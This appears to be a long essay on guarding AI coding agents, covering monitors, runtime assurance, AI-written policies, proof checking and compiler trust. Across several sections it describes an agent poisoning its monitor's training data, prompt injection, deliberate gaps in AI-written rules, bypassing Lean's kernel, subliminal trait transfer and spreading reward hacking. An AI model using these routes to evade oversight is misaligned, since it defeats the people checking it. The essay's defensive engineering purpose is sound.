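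Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still defends killswitches, arguing that operators handle surprises better when they have more ways to change a running system. That is a good reason to have them, but each killswitch is also trusted code that rarely runs, so engineers need to test it on every kind of rule it might have to disable.

### Repair without a person

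Programs can also write repairs. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software* (Perkins and colleagues, 2009) describes ClearView, a research system that repaired Windows programs while they ran. ClearView first monitored normal runs to learn invariants, such as a variable never being negative. When a separate detector detected an attack, ClearView looked for invariants that the attack had broken. It then generated patches to enforce those invariants, tried them in the running program, and discarded any that failed or did damage.

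An outside red team wrote ten exploits and used them to attack a copy of the Firefox browser protected by ClearView. ClearView blocked all ten, and for seven it produced a patch that kept the browser working through the attack. The red team also tried to trick ClearView into installing a harmful patch, but failed.

This is good evidence that automatic repair can work under attack, at least when a separate detector can reliably recognise failure. ClearView's detectors looked for low-level events, such as a program jumping to code it should never run. The payment company has no comparable signal for an edit that will expose a customer's name next month. An automatic repair program there would have to rely on the monitor it was repairing to recognise failures.

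Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the more cautious process the company now uses to turn failures into rules for an AI guardrail. After incidents, the company adds to an internal rulebook. An expert proposes a rule, and once the company approves it, AI reviewers check code changes against it and send possible violations for extra human review. One rule bans the programming shortcut that turned November's oversized file into a crash. The company says these rules would have stopped the code behind both 2025 outages, though it wrote them knowing what had gone wrong. Incidents can prompt changes to the guardrail, but people still decide what each rule says.

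### When the guarded system supplies the data

A safeguard that learns from experience usually learns from the system it checks, as the payment company's monitor does. Cloudflare's bot detectors likewise learn from traffic that includes the bots. If such a safeguard keeps updating itself, the party it checks can behave in ways that influence what the safeguard will accept later.

An agent can weaken its monitor without intending to. Suppose the agent makes 500 harmless edits that add technical details to error messages. A monitor retrained on them learns that such edits are usually fine, so it becomes more likely to pass one that adds a customer's name. An agent trying to weaken the monitor could submit the same 500 edits, and someone inspecting them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

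Training labels can make this worse. Suppose the company retrains its monitor every month and labels an edit harmless if the monitor passed it and nobody complained. The agent makes five harmful edits a day, or 150 in a 30-day month. A monitor that misses 20% lets 30 of them through. If staff notice ten of those, the other 20 enter the training data as examples of harmless edits, even though they are the ones the monitor most needs to learn to refuse.

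The same labels also hide the problem. The company knows of 130 harmful edits, and the monitor missed ten of them, so the measured miss rate is about 8%, while the true rate is 20%. Checking a random sample of the edits that passed would help only a little, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about one harmful edit. The company would do better to have people write many kinds of harmful edits, test each new monitor on them, and keep them out of the training data.

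*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the related question of when a verified safety layer in a self-driving car may use information from the learned system it guards. The safety layer brakes if the learned system misses an obstacle. On its own, it would also brake for obstacles in neighbouring lanes, so it uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are.

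They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. If only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still catches the mistake. The guarantee breaks if the borrowed information comes from upstream, meaning from a stage that also feeds the obstacle detector. Suppose a fault in that stage has already blinded the obstacle detector. If f₃ is the chance that the fault also misleads the safety layer, and f₁ is the chance that a missed obstacle then leads to an unsafe action, the chance of an unsafe action is

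f₁ × f₃,

where before it was zero. Independence is harder to establish than to assume. In the main experiments, both detectors' outputs came from a single network working on the same camera and laser data, so a fault in any part they shared would count as upstream.

Training data from the agent is an upstream source in much the same sense, because whatever makes the agent write a bad edit can also shape the monitor that judges it. Bansal and colleagues consider a single pass from sensors to controls and exclude feedback loops, so their proof doesn't cover retraining. Their distinction is still useful for choosing sources. For example, a customer's complaint about a leaked name gives the company information the agent did not write, unlike the agent's own description of the edit.

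One precaution is to let automatic updates add refusals but require a person to review any change that removes one, the same rule that applies to monitors. The agent could still train the guard to refuse too much. The 2019 outage shows that even a rule that cannot block anything can bring down the system it runs on. After the November outage, Cloudflare planned to check configuration files from its own systems as strictly as files from users. The payment company should check its monitor's training data just as strictly.

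### Checking the recovery plan each time

The Simplex designs described earlier depend on a fallback that engineers have verified in advance, so the fallback is hard to change while in use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. Its fallback may be an unverified neural network, and may even be wrong, because a decision module checks each recovery plan before relying on it.

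The module always stores one plan that has passed its check. A plan is a list of commands, and it passes only if the machine would obey every safety rule while carrying out the list and then repeating the last command forever. For a drone, the last command might be to stay on the ground. If xᵢ is the machine's state at step i and sᵢ is the stored plan, one cycle goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller reads xᵢ and proposes a command, zᵢ.
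2. The fallback writes a new plan, tᵢ, that starts with zᵢ and then tries to reach safety.
3. The decision module works out what tᵢ would do from xᵢ. If the plan passes, it replaces sᵢ. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps sᵢ.
4. The module sends the first command of the stored plan to the machine and saves the rest as sᵢ₊₁.
5. The machine carries out the command and moves to xᵢ₊₁.

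Suppose a car is 70 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second. It can slow by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. The controller's proposed action is to hold this speed for one second, and the fallback adds braking after that. The car would travel 20 metres before braking and 40 metres while braking, stopping 10 metres from the wall, so the plan passes.

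A second later, the car is 50 metres from the wall and the controller again proposes to keep going. The new plan would need 60 metres to stop, so the module rejects it and follows the stored plan's next command, which is to brake. The car stops 10 metres from the wall. If an engineer had just installed a faulty fallback that did not brake, the module would have rejected the plan using it too, and the car would have stopped in the same place.

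Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The machine starts with a safe plan. After it carries out the first command, the rest of that plan is still safe, and the module replaces it only with another safe plan. A module that rejected every new plan would also keep the machine safe, so they also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands always leave a way to recover, the other controller finds that way, and the module accepts it.

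They tested the design on simulated F-16s flying towards one another, with neural networks as the fallback. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With the decision module set to 1,500 feet, the closest pair stayed 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The module let them come within 1,600 feet of each other, so it interfered less with their intended routes.

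People still have to trust the decision module, the sensors, the low-level controls that carry out commands, the first plan, and the model that predicts how the machine will move. In a test with 15 aircraft, the closest pair came within 1,500.5 feet of each other, where the minimum allowed was 1,500. That half-foot margin shows how precisely the module can work, but it leaves almost no room for error in the model. The module can allow for uncertainty by computing every state the machine might reach, which took about two milliseconds in a test with seven robots. If either controller could crash the computer that the module runs on, the proof would no longer apply, so Mehmood and colleagues suggest giving the controllers separate hardware.

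Other designs also allow some parts to change or fail in operation:

| Design | What may change or be wrong in operation | What engineers must establish first |
|---|---|---|
| Original Simplex | The advanced controller | The fallback and decision module are correct |
| Simplex with a neural controller that retrains in operation | The advanced controller, including what it learns | The fallback is correct |
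| Black-Box Simplex | Both the advanced controller and the fallback | The decision module, model and first plan are correct |
| Synergistic Simplex | The learned obstacle detector | The safety layer is correct, and the lane information is independent and correct |

In the retraining design, which Mehmood and colleagues cite, only the guarded controller learns. Black-Box Simplex allows the most learning, since its fallback could learn as well. None of these designs lets the part that makes the final decision learn while it is in use.

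The payment company could use the same idea. Before installing an edit, the gate would require a plan for undoing it, run both on a copy of the service, and install the edit only if the copy returned to an approved state within a minute. The agent itself could write the plan, because the gate would test it. This test would have caught the slower fallback described earlier, which took three minutes while the guard still used a figure of twenty seconds.

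But the copy only models the live service and has no real customers. Restoring a deleted record in the copy is easier than recalling one leaked from the live service. The last approved build, unlike a parked car, may also stop being safe when somebody finds a flaw in it. The check therefore suits edits that the company can undo in practice, and the rest need approval before they take effect.

### An order for emergency repairs

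The outages and designs above suggest an order of work for the error-message gap that the engineers found on Monday morning.

1. **Enter a safe state.** The gate stops installing the agent's edits while the payment service keeps running. The engineers also check whether the last approved build already contains a message that prints names. If so, restoring it would not be safe, and they need an earlier build or a correction made by hand.

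2. **Apply the narrowest restriction that closes the gap.** A rule that holds every edit to an error message would stop the leak, but it would have held 600 edits last month, or 20 a day. The managers can examine only 15 a day and already receive about 14. A rule limited to messages that print a database field would have held 30 in the month, so it fits. The engineers put it in the policy file, not in new code, and make sure that it can't block the fallback.

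3. **Test it on recorded cases.** The engineers run the known leaks, new variants of them, and last month's ordinary edits through the repaired gate. They measure time and memory as well as decisions, because Cloudflare's 2019 tests measured only decisions. They also use every field that the rule can read, including with missing values and values of the wrong type, which might have exposed the CrowdStrike fault.

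4. **Release it in stages.** The first stage covers 1% of the agent's edits, and the rest wait. If the old gate handled the remaining 99%, the gap would stay open for them. Had CrowdStrike's faulty update gone first to 1% of the machines it reached, and had the company stopped there, it would have crashed about 85,000 devices instead of 8.5 million.

5. **Keep the last verified version ready.** Cloudflare's rollback plan in 2019 involved building the whole firewall twice, which took too long. The company now falls back on the last configuration known to work if a new one is unreadable. It has also set up backup access for 18 important services and rehearsed with more than 200 staff in April 2026. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, go further for small embedded computers and keep the original software in memory that nothing can alter while the system is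 running. A restart then always brings back the original, although that includes any gap the repair had closed.

6. **Set an expiry date.** An emergency rule that works tends to stay, along with whatever it broke that nobody noticed. This one might expire after seven days. Expiry must not simply delete the rule, because that would reopen the gap. If nobody has reviewed it by then, the gate should refuse all changes to error messages until somebody does. Abdi and colleagues use a similar principle in a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless a working program keeps resetting it.

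7. **Review it in full.** Somebody who did not write the repair assigns it to one of the classes of change described earlier, repeats the affected tests, and compares the result with the last fully verified version. The reviewer also looks for other gaps of the same kind. After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare's engineers inspected all 3,868 of their managed firewall rules for similar patterns.

If the engineers decide to retrain the monitor, the temporary rule can cover the gap until the new version has had its three weeks of verification. The company then doesn't have to choose between using an untested monitor and leaving the gap open.

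### When waiting is more dangerous

An imperfect repair can still be better than a delay. Suppose leaving a gap open costs h an hour, further testing would take T hours, and a bad repair would cost L. If the testing would lower the chance of a bad repair by q, it is worth waiting when

h × T < q × L.

Suppose the payment company loses an average of $1,000 an hour through the gap. Six more hours of testing would cut the chance of a bad repair from 5% to 1%, and a bad repair would cause a $500,000 outage. Waiting would cost $6,000 but reduce the expected loss from a bad repair by $20,000, so the engineers should wait. If an attacker is already using the gap and losses reach $20,000 an hour, waiting would cost $120,000, so they should install the repair now.

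This comparison assumes that the gap stays open during the tests. If the company can pause the agent for $500 an hour in lost work, six hours of testing costs $3,000 even during an attack, and waiting is the better choice again. A hurried repair is therefore easiest to justify when no safe state exists. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and if Cloudflare protected a website by refusing all its visitors, it would cause much of the harm the attacker intended.

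The estimates will be rough, and q is especially hard to know. It is often easier to judge the lasting effects of each mistake. If a rule refuses too many edits, the company can remove it within minutes, but it can't recover a customer's records once somebody has copied them. When the engineers are unsure and the repair can only make the gate refuse more edits, they have good reason to act early, as long as the refusals don't block something urgent and they have checked that the rule won't crash the gate.

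Changes made on the same day can also differ in urgency. In December 2025, Cloudflare urgently needed to protect its customers from the React flaw, yet it released that protection gradually. The change that caused the outage only turned off a testing tool, but it went everywhere at once because that was how the control worked. The 2019 rule wasn't urgent either. After that outage, Cloudflare planned to release ordinary rules in stages and keep the immediate route for active attacks.

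The payment company can enforce the same distinction by asking anyone who wants to skip a stage to write down what harm they expect during the hours they would save. It should also count how often people use the emergency route. A team that uses it every week has in effect changed its normal approval process, and that change needs its own review.

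## Letting an AI system write the guard

The payment company's engineers wrote the temporary rule by hand on the Monday they found the gap in their monitor. A language model could have drafted it in seconds, along with tests for the rule and new training examples for the monitor. Leading AI laboratories already use AI this way to write their own software. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, although people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of the changes.

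Hand-written rules also tend to cover less than a guard should. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, started from a safety policy of 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records. Earlier researchers had turned only 23 of those rules into enforceable code by hand.

The main worry is that an AI system writing the guard may share the weaknesses of the agent the guard is supposed to restrain. If the agent does not recognise a certain kind of leak, a similar model may leave it out of the rules. Even models from different companies make some of the same errors. A model with aims of its own might also leave a gap on purpose. Gaps in the rules are hard to find afterwards. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, point out that a memory error can reveal itself by crashing a program. But one user reading another's records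 is a fault only if somebody has stated that this must not happen.

How much this matters depends on what the AI writes:

| What the AI writes | What an error can do | What can catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Nothing, if the checker works | The checker |
| Guard code | Make the gate misapply its rules | A proof or tests, given a correct specification |
| Policy rules | Permit harmful actions or block useful ones | Comparison with the old rules; a person reading a short file |
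| Tests | Let a faulty guard pass | Planting known faults and counting how many the tests find |
| Training data for a monitor | Teach the monitor to pass harmful edits | Measuring the trained monitor on edits from another source |
| Specifications | Make every check against them misleading | People who know what the company wants |

Proofs are the safest of these to delegate, although they are the hardest to write. A specification may be only one sentence long, but an error in it can pass every later check.

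### Rules and guards that models have written

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language in which each rule names an event, a condition and a response. One rule makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. The researchers first wrote rules by hand, then had OpenAI's o1 write rules from examples. They checked o1's rules only by trying them on the cases not used as examples.

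A person reading the rules could have spotted these failures. When asked to protect critical configuration files, o1 wrote rules that mainly covered the files in its examples. For a household robot that must not pour liquids with unsafe results, it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Its rule for a self-driving car made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres. The household results are also hard to interpret. The paper gives 95.56% as both the rules' precision and the share of risky cases they stopped, but it reports a recall of 70.96%. The rules may therefore have missed anywhere from 4% to 29% of the dangerous cases.

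In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a model write a new policy for each task and revise it as the agent works. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever an email from Alice requests. The first policy permits only a search for that email. Alice's email asks the agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post there. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The instruction might fool the model into proposing permission to send email, but an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, compares the proposed policy with the current one and detects that it permits more. Progent applies narrower policies automatically but requires approval for expansions.

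Only 6% of updates were expansions. In the main tests, few attacks succeeded even though the approver accepted every expansion to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. The solver only compares policies with each other, so it can't check whether the first policy was right. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend policy languages that allow such comparisons, so that people can work out how each addition changes an agent's overall powers.

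Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is one of them. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could describe a policy in ordinary language and have it converted to Cedar. A language model does the translation, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Software then checks that the rules refer to real tools and looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict one another. AWS reports a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no figures.

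The same analysis can compare an edited policy with the old one, which is surprisingly hard for people to do. In AWS's example, a shop gives bulk discounts on orders of 50 items or more unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone changes the exception to "unless the order includes a limited-edition product and exceeds 200 items". An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks like a restriction.

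Mondl and colleagues also generate Cedar rules, using one model to write them and another to judge whether they match the original policy. They replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through these rules, which blocked 30–58% of ordinary runs and 94–100% of those that tried to write to a record. The rules cover a lot, but a guard that refused every write would block all of the runs that tried to write. The agent in a recording also can't respond to a refusal, for instance by asking for the confirmation that a rule requires.

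*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the guard as a Python function, along with formal conditions that the function must satisfy. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, runs model-written tests, and uses a program verifier to prove that the function meets the conditions. No attacks succeeded on the main benchmark with any of the four models tested. But in the one test that added the steps one at a time, attacks had already fallen to zero before the proof step was added. A simpler guard that asked a model to judge each action also stopped every attack, though agents completed fewer tasks with it. The generated code therefore helped mostly by blocking more precisely.

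While the agent is running, VeriGuard also relies on a language model to read the agent's output and fill in the function's inputs. A proof that the function refuses transfers over $1,000 does not help if the model reads a $10,000 transfer as $100.

AutoCedar, the system by Vatsa and colleagues, establishes what a policy must do before any policy is written. It breaks the requirements into small conditions, and a reviewer approves each one, shown beside the sentence it came from. The software then uses these conditions to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A model writes policies until one passes, using a counterexample from the verifier after each failure.

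| System | What a model writes | What checks it | Measured safety | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Rules and the code for their conditions | Trials on new cases | Caught 87% of risky programs; prevented 5 of 8 traffic violations | Not measured as completed tasks; hand-written rules cut safe household tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| Progent | A policy for each task, and its updates | Solver; approval for expansions | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on one benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another | Little change |
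| VeriGuard | Guard code, conditions and tests | User, tests and program verifier | No successful attacks, against 50–64% without a guard | 57–85% of tasks completed under attack, against 62–100% with no attack or guard |
| Mondl and colleagues | Cedar rules | Cedar's tools and a second model | Blocked 94–100% of ordinary runs that tried to write | Not measured |
| AutoCedar | Conditions and Cedar policies | Reviewer and Cedar's verifier | 178 of 200 policies exactly right, against 132 for the same model working directly | Not measured with agents |

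Most of these policies apply to one action at a time. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS's new Dogwood language adds rules about sequences of actions, such as a ban on contacting outsiders after reading confidential data. Customers can also have these rules written from ordinary language, and they will probably be harder for a person to review than rules about single actions.

### An untrusted author and a small checker

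The strongest remedy lets anyone write the guard and puts the trust in a small program that checks the result. George Necula set out the idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), for people who want to run a stranger's program safely and at full speed:

1. The owner of the computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only entries 0 to 9 of a table.
2. The author writes the program and adds notes that help with the proof, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats.
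3. A tool works through the program and produces a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. The author proves the formula and sends the proof with the program.
5. The owner runs the same tool on the program that arrived, and a small checker confirms that the proof establishes the resulting formula.
6. If it does, the owner runs the program without further safety checks.

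Suppose the program stops if i is below 0 or above 9, and otherwise reads entry i. The formula is

not (i < 0 or i > 9) implies 0 ≤ i ≤ 9,

which is true for every whole number i. If somebody changes the 9 in the program to 10 on the way, the owner's tool produces

not (i < 0 or i > 10) implies 0 ≤ i ≤ 9.

This is false when i is 10, so no valid proof of it exists. The owner doesn't need to know who wrote or handled the program. If someone changes the program and the proof is still valid, the program is still safe.

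In an earlier experiment, Necula and Peter Lee (1996) used the method for small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system. The programs ran faster than those made safe by the other methods the two researchers tried. The owner still has to trust the policy, the tool that produces the formula, and the checker. Appel and colleagues reduced these to under 2,700 lines of code in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003).

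Now that AI has made proofs much easier to write, the method can handle far larger ones. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at a line a second without a break would take more than six months.

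Nobody had to read the proof, because Lean's kernel, which is only several thousand lines long, checks whether each step is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes his own computer checks, which also confirmed the proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

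The Riemann hypothesis suits this method unusually well because people had agreed on what it means long before AI could prove it. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained the statement, which takes only a few lines once the library has defined the terms. The payment company has no agreed statement of what it means to expose a customer's records.

Agenra uses a Lean core as a guard and applies the same division of labour to changes in an agent's permissions. Each permission has a limit on its use, and the core counts each call against the first permission in the list that fits. As a result, a change that seems only to allow more can block legitimate work and allow something forbidden. Suppose the list permits one deletion of file B, followed by one deletion of file A, and someone widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent then deletes A first, it uses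 up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A twice.

To detect revisions that break sequences of calls that worked before, untrusted code generates an argument that every such sequence will still work, and Lean checks the argument. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions they had written themselves. The checks certified all 21 that kept the old sequences working and none of the 30 that did not. In separate timings, checking typically took about a tenth of a second. An AI could safely propose these arguments because Lean rejects invalid ones.

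The certificate covers only the property it states. When the researchers raised the limit on sending a report from one to two, the revision passed because everything that had worked still worked. The agent could then send the report twice, with a fresh approval each time.

### Flaws in the checker

Proof checkers have bugs too. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Sozeau and colleagues, reports that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Many parts of its code rely on unstated invariants that later changes can easily break.

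Honest users seldom run into a bug that lets a proof checker accept a false proof, and when they do, they are likely to notice that they have proved something absurd. An AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work is more likely to find such a bug, even without intending to.

The AI system may also bypass Lean's kernel, which checks proofs. Lean accepts a file with a placeholder in place of a proof and only prints a warning. An author can add an axiom that assumes the result. A program that runs while Lean reads the file can insert a theorem that the kernel has not checked. Reviewers should therefore list every axiom the final theorem relies on and recheck the finished proof with a separate program in a clean environment.

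A second checker helps further, because if the company requires both to accept, a false proof has to get past both. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a checker that can verify all of Mathlib in 20–50% more time than the original. Two checkers with a common design may still share a flaw, but this is a much smaller worry than 17 million unread lines.

### A valid proof of the wrong rule

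Even a perfect checker establishes only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the payment company decides that its agent may edit documentation without review. An AI writes the guard's code, the specification and the proof. If p is the path of the file that the agent wants to edit, they are:

- **Code:** allow(p) is true exactly when p starts with "docs/".
- **Specification:** for every p, if allow(p) is true, then p starts with "docs/".
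- **Proof:** take any p for which allow(p) is true. By the definition of allow, p starts with "docs/".

The checker correctly accepts the proof. Then the agent proposes an edit to "docs/../payments/refunds.py". In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so this path leads to the refund code in the payments folder. The gate allows the edit because the path starts with "docs/".

Tests from the same author would probably not have helped, because an author who forgot the two dots when writing the rule is likely to forget them again when writing the tests. The specification should have been about the file itself: if allow(p) is true, then the file that p leads to is inside the docs folder. The old code fails this specification, and a verifier could give the refund path as a counterexample. But the proof now depends on a correct description of how the operating system follows paths, including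 links between folders, and somebody has to check that description too.

This sort of error survived in 19 of the 197 policies that AutoCedar completed. All 19 passed every check but were still wrong because the approved target was wrong. Seventeen of them permitted something they should have refused. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets band members download her album. If the AI translates this as "the user's role is band member", members of every band can download it, and no later check can detect the mistake.

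Rules about the order of actions allow subtler errors. An example rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. If a planted instruction can make the agent look up the attacker's account first, a transfer to that account satisfies the rule. The rule is safe only if the lookup tool rejects accounts that the user has not chosen.

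The best defence is to write down examples of what the guard must refuse before reading the AI's specification. Someone who reads the specification first is likely to think of examples that fit it.

### What a guard can inherit from its author

A guard can also inherit faults that nobody could find by reading it. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, gave an example in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). A compiler turns the source code people read into the machine code computers run. He showed how to alter a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice the change, so he also had the compiler recognise its own source and insert both alterations into each new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the source. After that, clean source would produce a corrupt compiler, which would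 produce a corrupt login program.

David A. Wheeler's diverse double-compiling (2005) can expose the trick. Suppose the suspect compiler, A, is meant to be the result of compiling its own source code, S, with itself.

1. Compile S with an unrelated second compiler. This gives a new copy of the compiler, which should behave like A even though its machine code is different.
2. Use the new copy to compile S again.
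3. Compare the result with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden alteration, the two match, because compilers that do what S describes produced both from the same source. A hidden alteration in A shows up as a difference unless the second compiler contains a matching one. The method needs compilers that produce the same output every time. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so people still have to read S.

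The payment company could use this method on the tools that build its gate, especially if an AI wrote them. It can't use it on the monitor, because a model's weights have no readable source and training twice on the same data rarely produces identical weights.

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can inherit traits from another model through training data that seems unrelated to them. The researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second model on the lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% afterwards. In another experiment, the first model had learned to behave badly from training on insecure code, and the researchers also filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.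 A second model trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful or hostile answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for controls.

The effect appeared when both models had the same starting point, or very similar ones, and mostly disappeared when they came from different families. A simplified calculation shows why. Let Δ_T be the small change in parameters that gave the first model, the teacher, its trait. Let J describe how outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ_T. One training step of size α, which reduces the square of that difference, changes the student's parameters by

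Δ_S = αJᵀJΔ_T, and so Δ_T · Δ_S = α|JΔ_T|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, and usually moves some way towards it, even if the training inputs are unrelated to the trait. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the result no longer follows.

Reading or filtering training data is therefore a weak defence when a related model produced the data. In these experiments, the second model learned to imitate the first. A monitor that learns to label edits likewise imitates whoever wrote the labels, so the payment company should be most careful about labels from a model that shares the monitor's starting point. Using an unrelated model removes most of this risk.

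### AI systems that review each other

AI can write rules faster than people can read them, so companies will want AI reviewers. Some of the systems above already use them. Mondl and colleagues had one of Google's Gemini models judge rules written by another, which makes shared errors more likely. When VeriGuard runs without a user, it answers its own questions about ambiguous requests by choosing the most plausible reading.

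AI reviewers might also learn to cheat from the AI systems whose work they review. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

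Vaid's agents worked in teams, and a reviewer that only reads a finished rule may be less easily influenced by the author. But reviewers that share a workspace with the author are in much the same position as the teammates. The payment company should give each AI reviewer the proposed rule, the specification and the test results, but not the author's working notes or other reviewers' verdicts. It should start every review with a fresh copy of the model, in case an earlier author's shortcuts have influenced the previous copy. If a reviewer catches an author cheating, deleting the cheat from shared records is safer than leaving it marked "rejected".

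The company can also test its reviewers by slipping in rules with known faults. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50, it misses about 10% of faults like those. Someone has to keep inventing new faults, and the figure is weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches faults that an author has deliberately hidden.

### A guard that certifies its own successor

Logic limits how far a trustworthy guard can stand in for outside review by approving its own replacement. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes this limit for agents that act only on proof. The argument also applies to a guard that permits an action only after proving, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe, and whose proposed successor will follow the same rule.

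1. To approve the successor, the guard must prove in T that every action the successor permits will be safe.
2. It doesn't know which actions those will be, only that the successor will have a proof in T that each one is safe.
3. So for every action b, it needs to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe".

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any consistent theory that can express ordinary arithmetic. If Prov(P) means that T proves P, the theorem is:

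if T proves (Prov(P) implies P), then T proves P.

A guard that could complete the third step for every action could therefore prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. T's proofs would be worthless if T could prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true.

The guard can still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable, but the next successor would then need an even weaker one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer partial ways around this, each with technical drawbacks. Other researchers replaced proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that comes to trust its own future estimates, though it is far too slow to use. A more practical objection is that no company requires a guard to prove in advance that everything its successor does will be safe. Engineers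 accept new versions based on tests and experience, which Löb's theorem does not restrict.

An external checker such as Lean avoids much of the problem even when the company wants a proof. The payment company's gate compares actions with a policy file and does not search for proofs. "The new gate never permits what the policy file forbids" is a statement about one program, and Lean can check a proof of it without first proving that Lean itself is reliable. People trust Lean because they have read its kernel, found and fixed bugs in it, and compared its results with those of other checkers.

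The same limit applies when someone wants to replace the checker. Sozeau and colleagues ran into it when they used Coq to verify a checker for Coq's own logic. They had to assume a key property of that logic because Coq could not prove it. Engineers can still replace the checker if they prove that the new one accepts only proofs the old one would also accept. This is another ordinary fact about two programs, and it lets them rely on the new checker for the same reasons as the old one.

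### Who writes and who approves

People should decide what the specification means. At the payment company, these should be someone from the payments team, who knows what counts as a customer record, and a security engineer, who knows how attackers might read the specification. An AI can help by pointing out what they left unsaid. AutoCedar, for instance, prompts people to say whether a list of permitted cases is complete when the requirements don't make this clear. An AI may also draft the formal version, but two people should test the draft against examples they wrote beforehand.

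Once the specification is fixed, an AI can write the guard's code and proofs. This AI should come from a different model family than the coding agent and have no access to the live service. It can also write tests, but the company needs other tests that it has never seen. The company can train the monitor on AI-written data only if it then tests the monitor on harmful edits from another source.

Changes that only add refusals are already routine, so software can approve them once a solver has confirmed this and checked that the fallback still works. Any change that permits new actions should require a person's approval. If such changes made up 6% of updates, the share Shi and colleagues found, people would have six to read carefully in a week with 100 updates. They should see the newly permitted actions, with examples, and any difference in the specification or its assumptions, but they don't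 need to read the proof.

The coding agent must not write, review or approve any part of its own guard, including the labels its monitor is trained on. No AI should approve a change to the checker, because every proof the company relies on depends on the checker.
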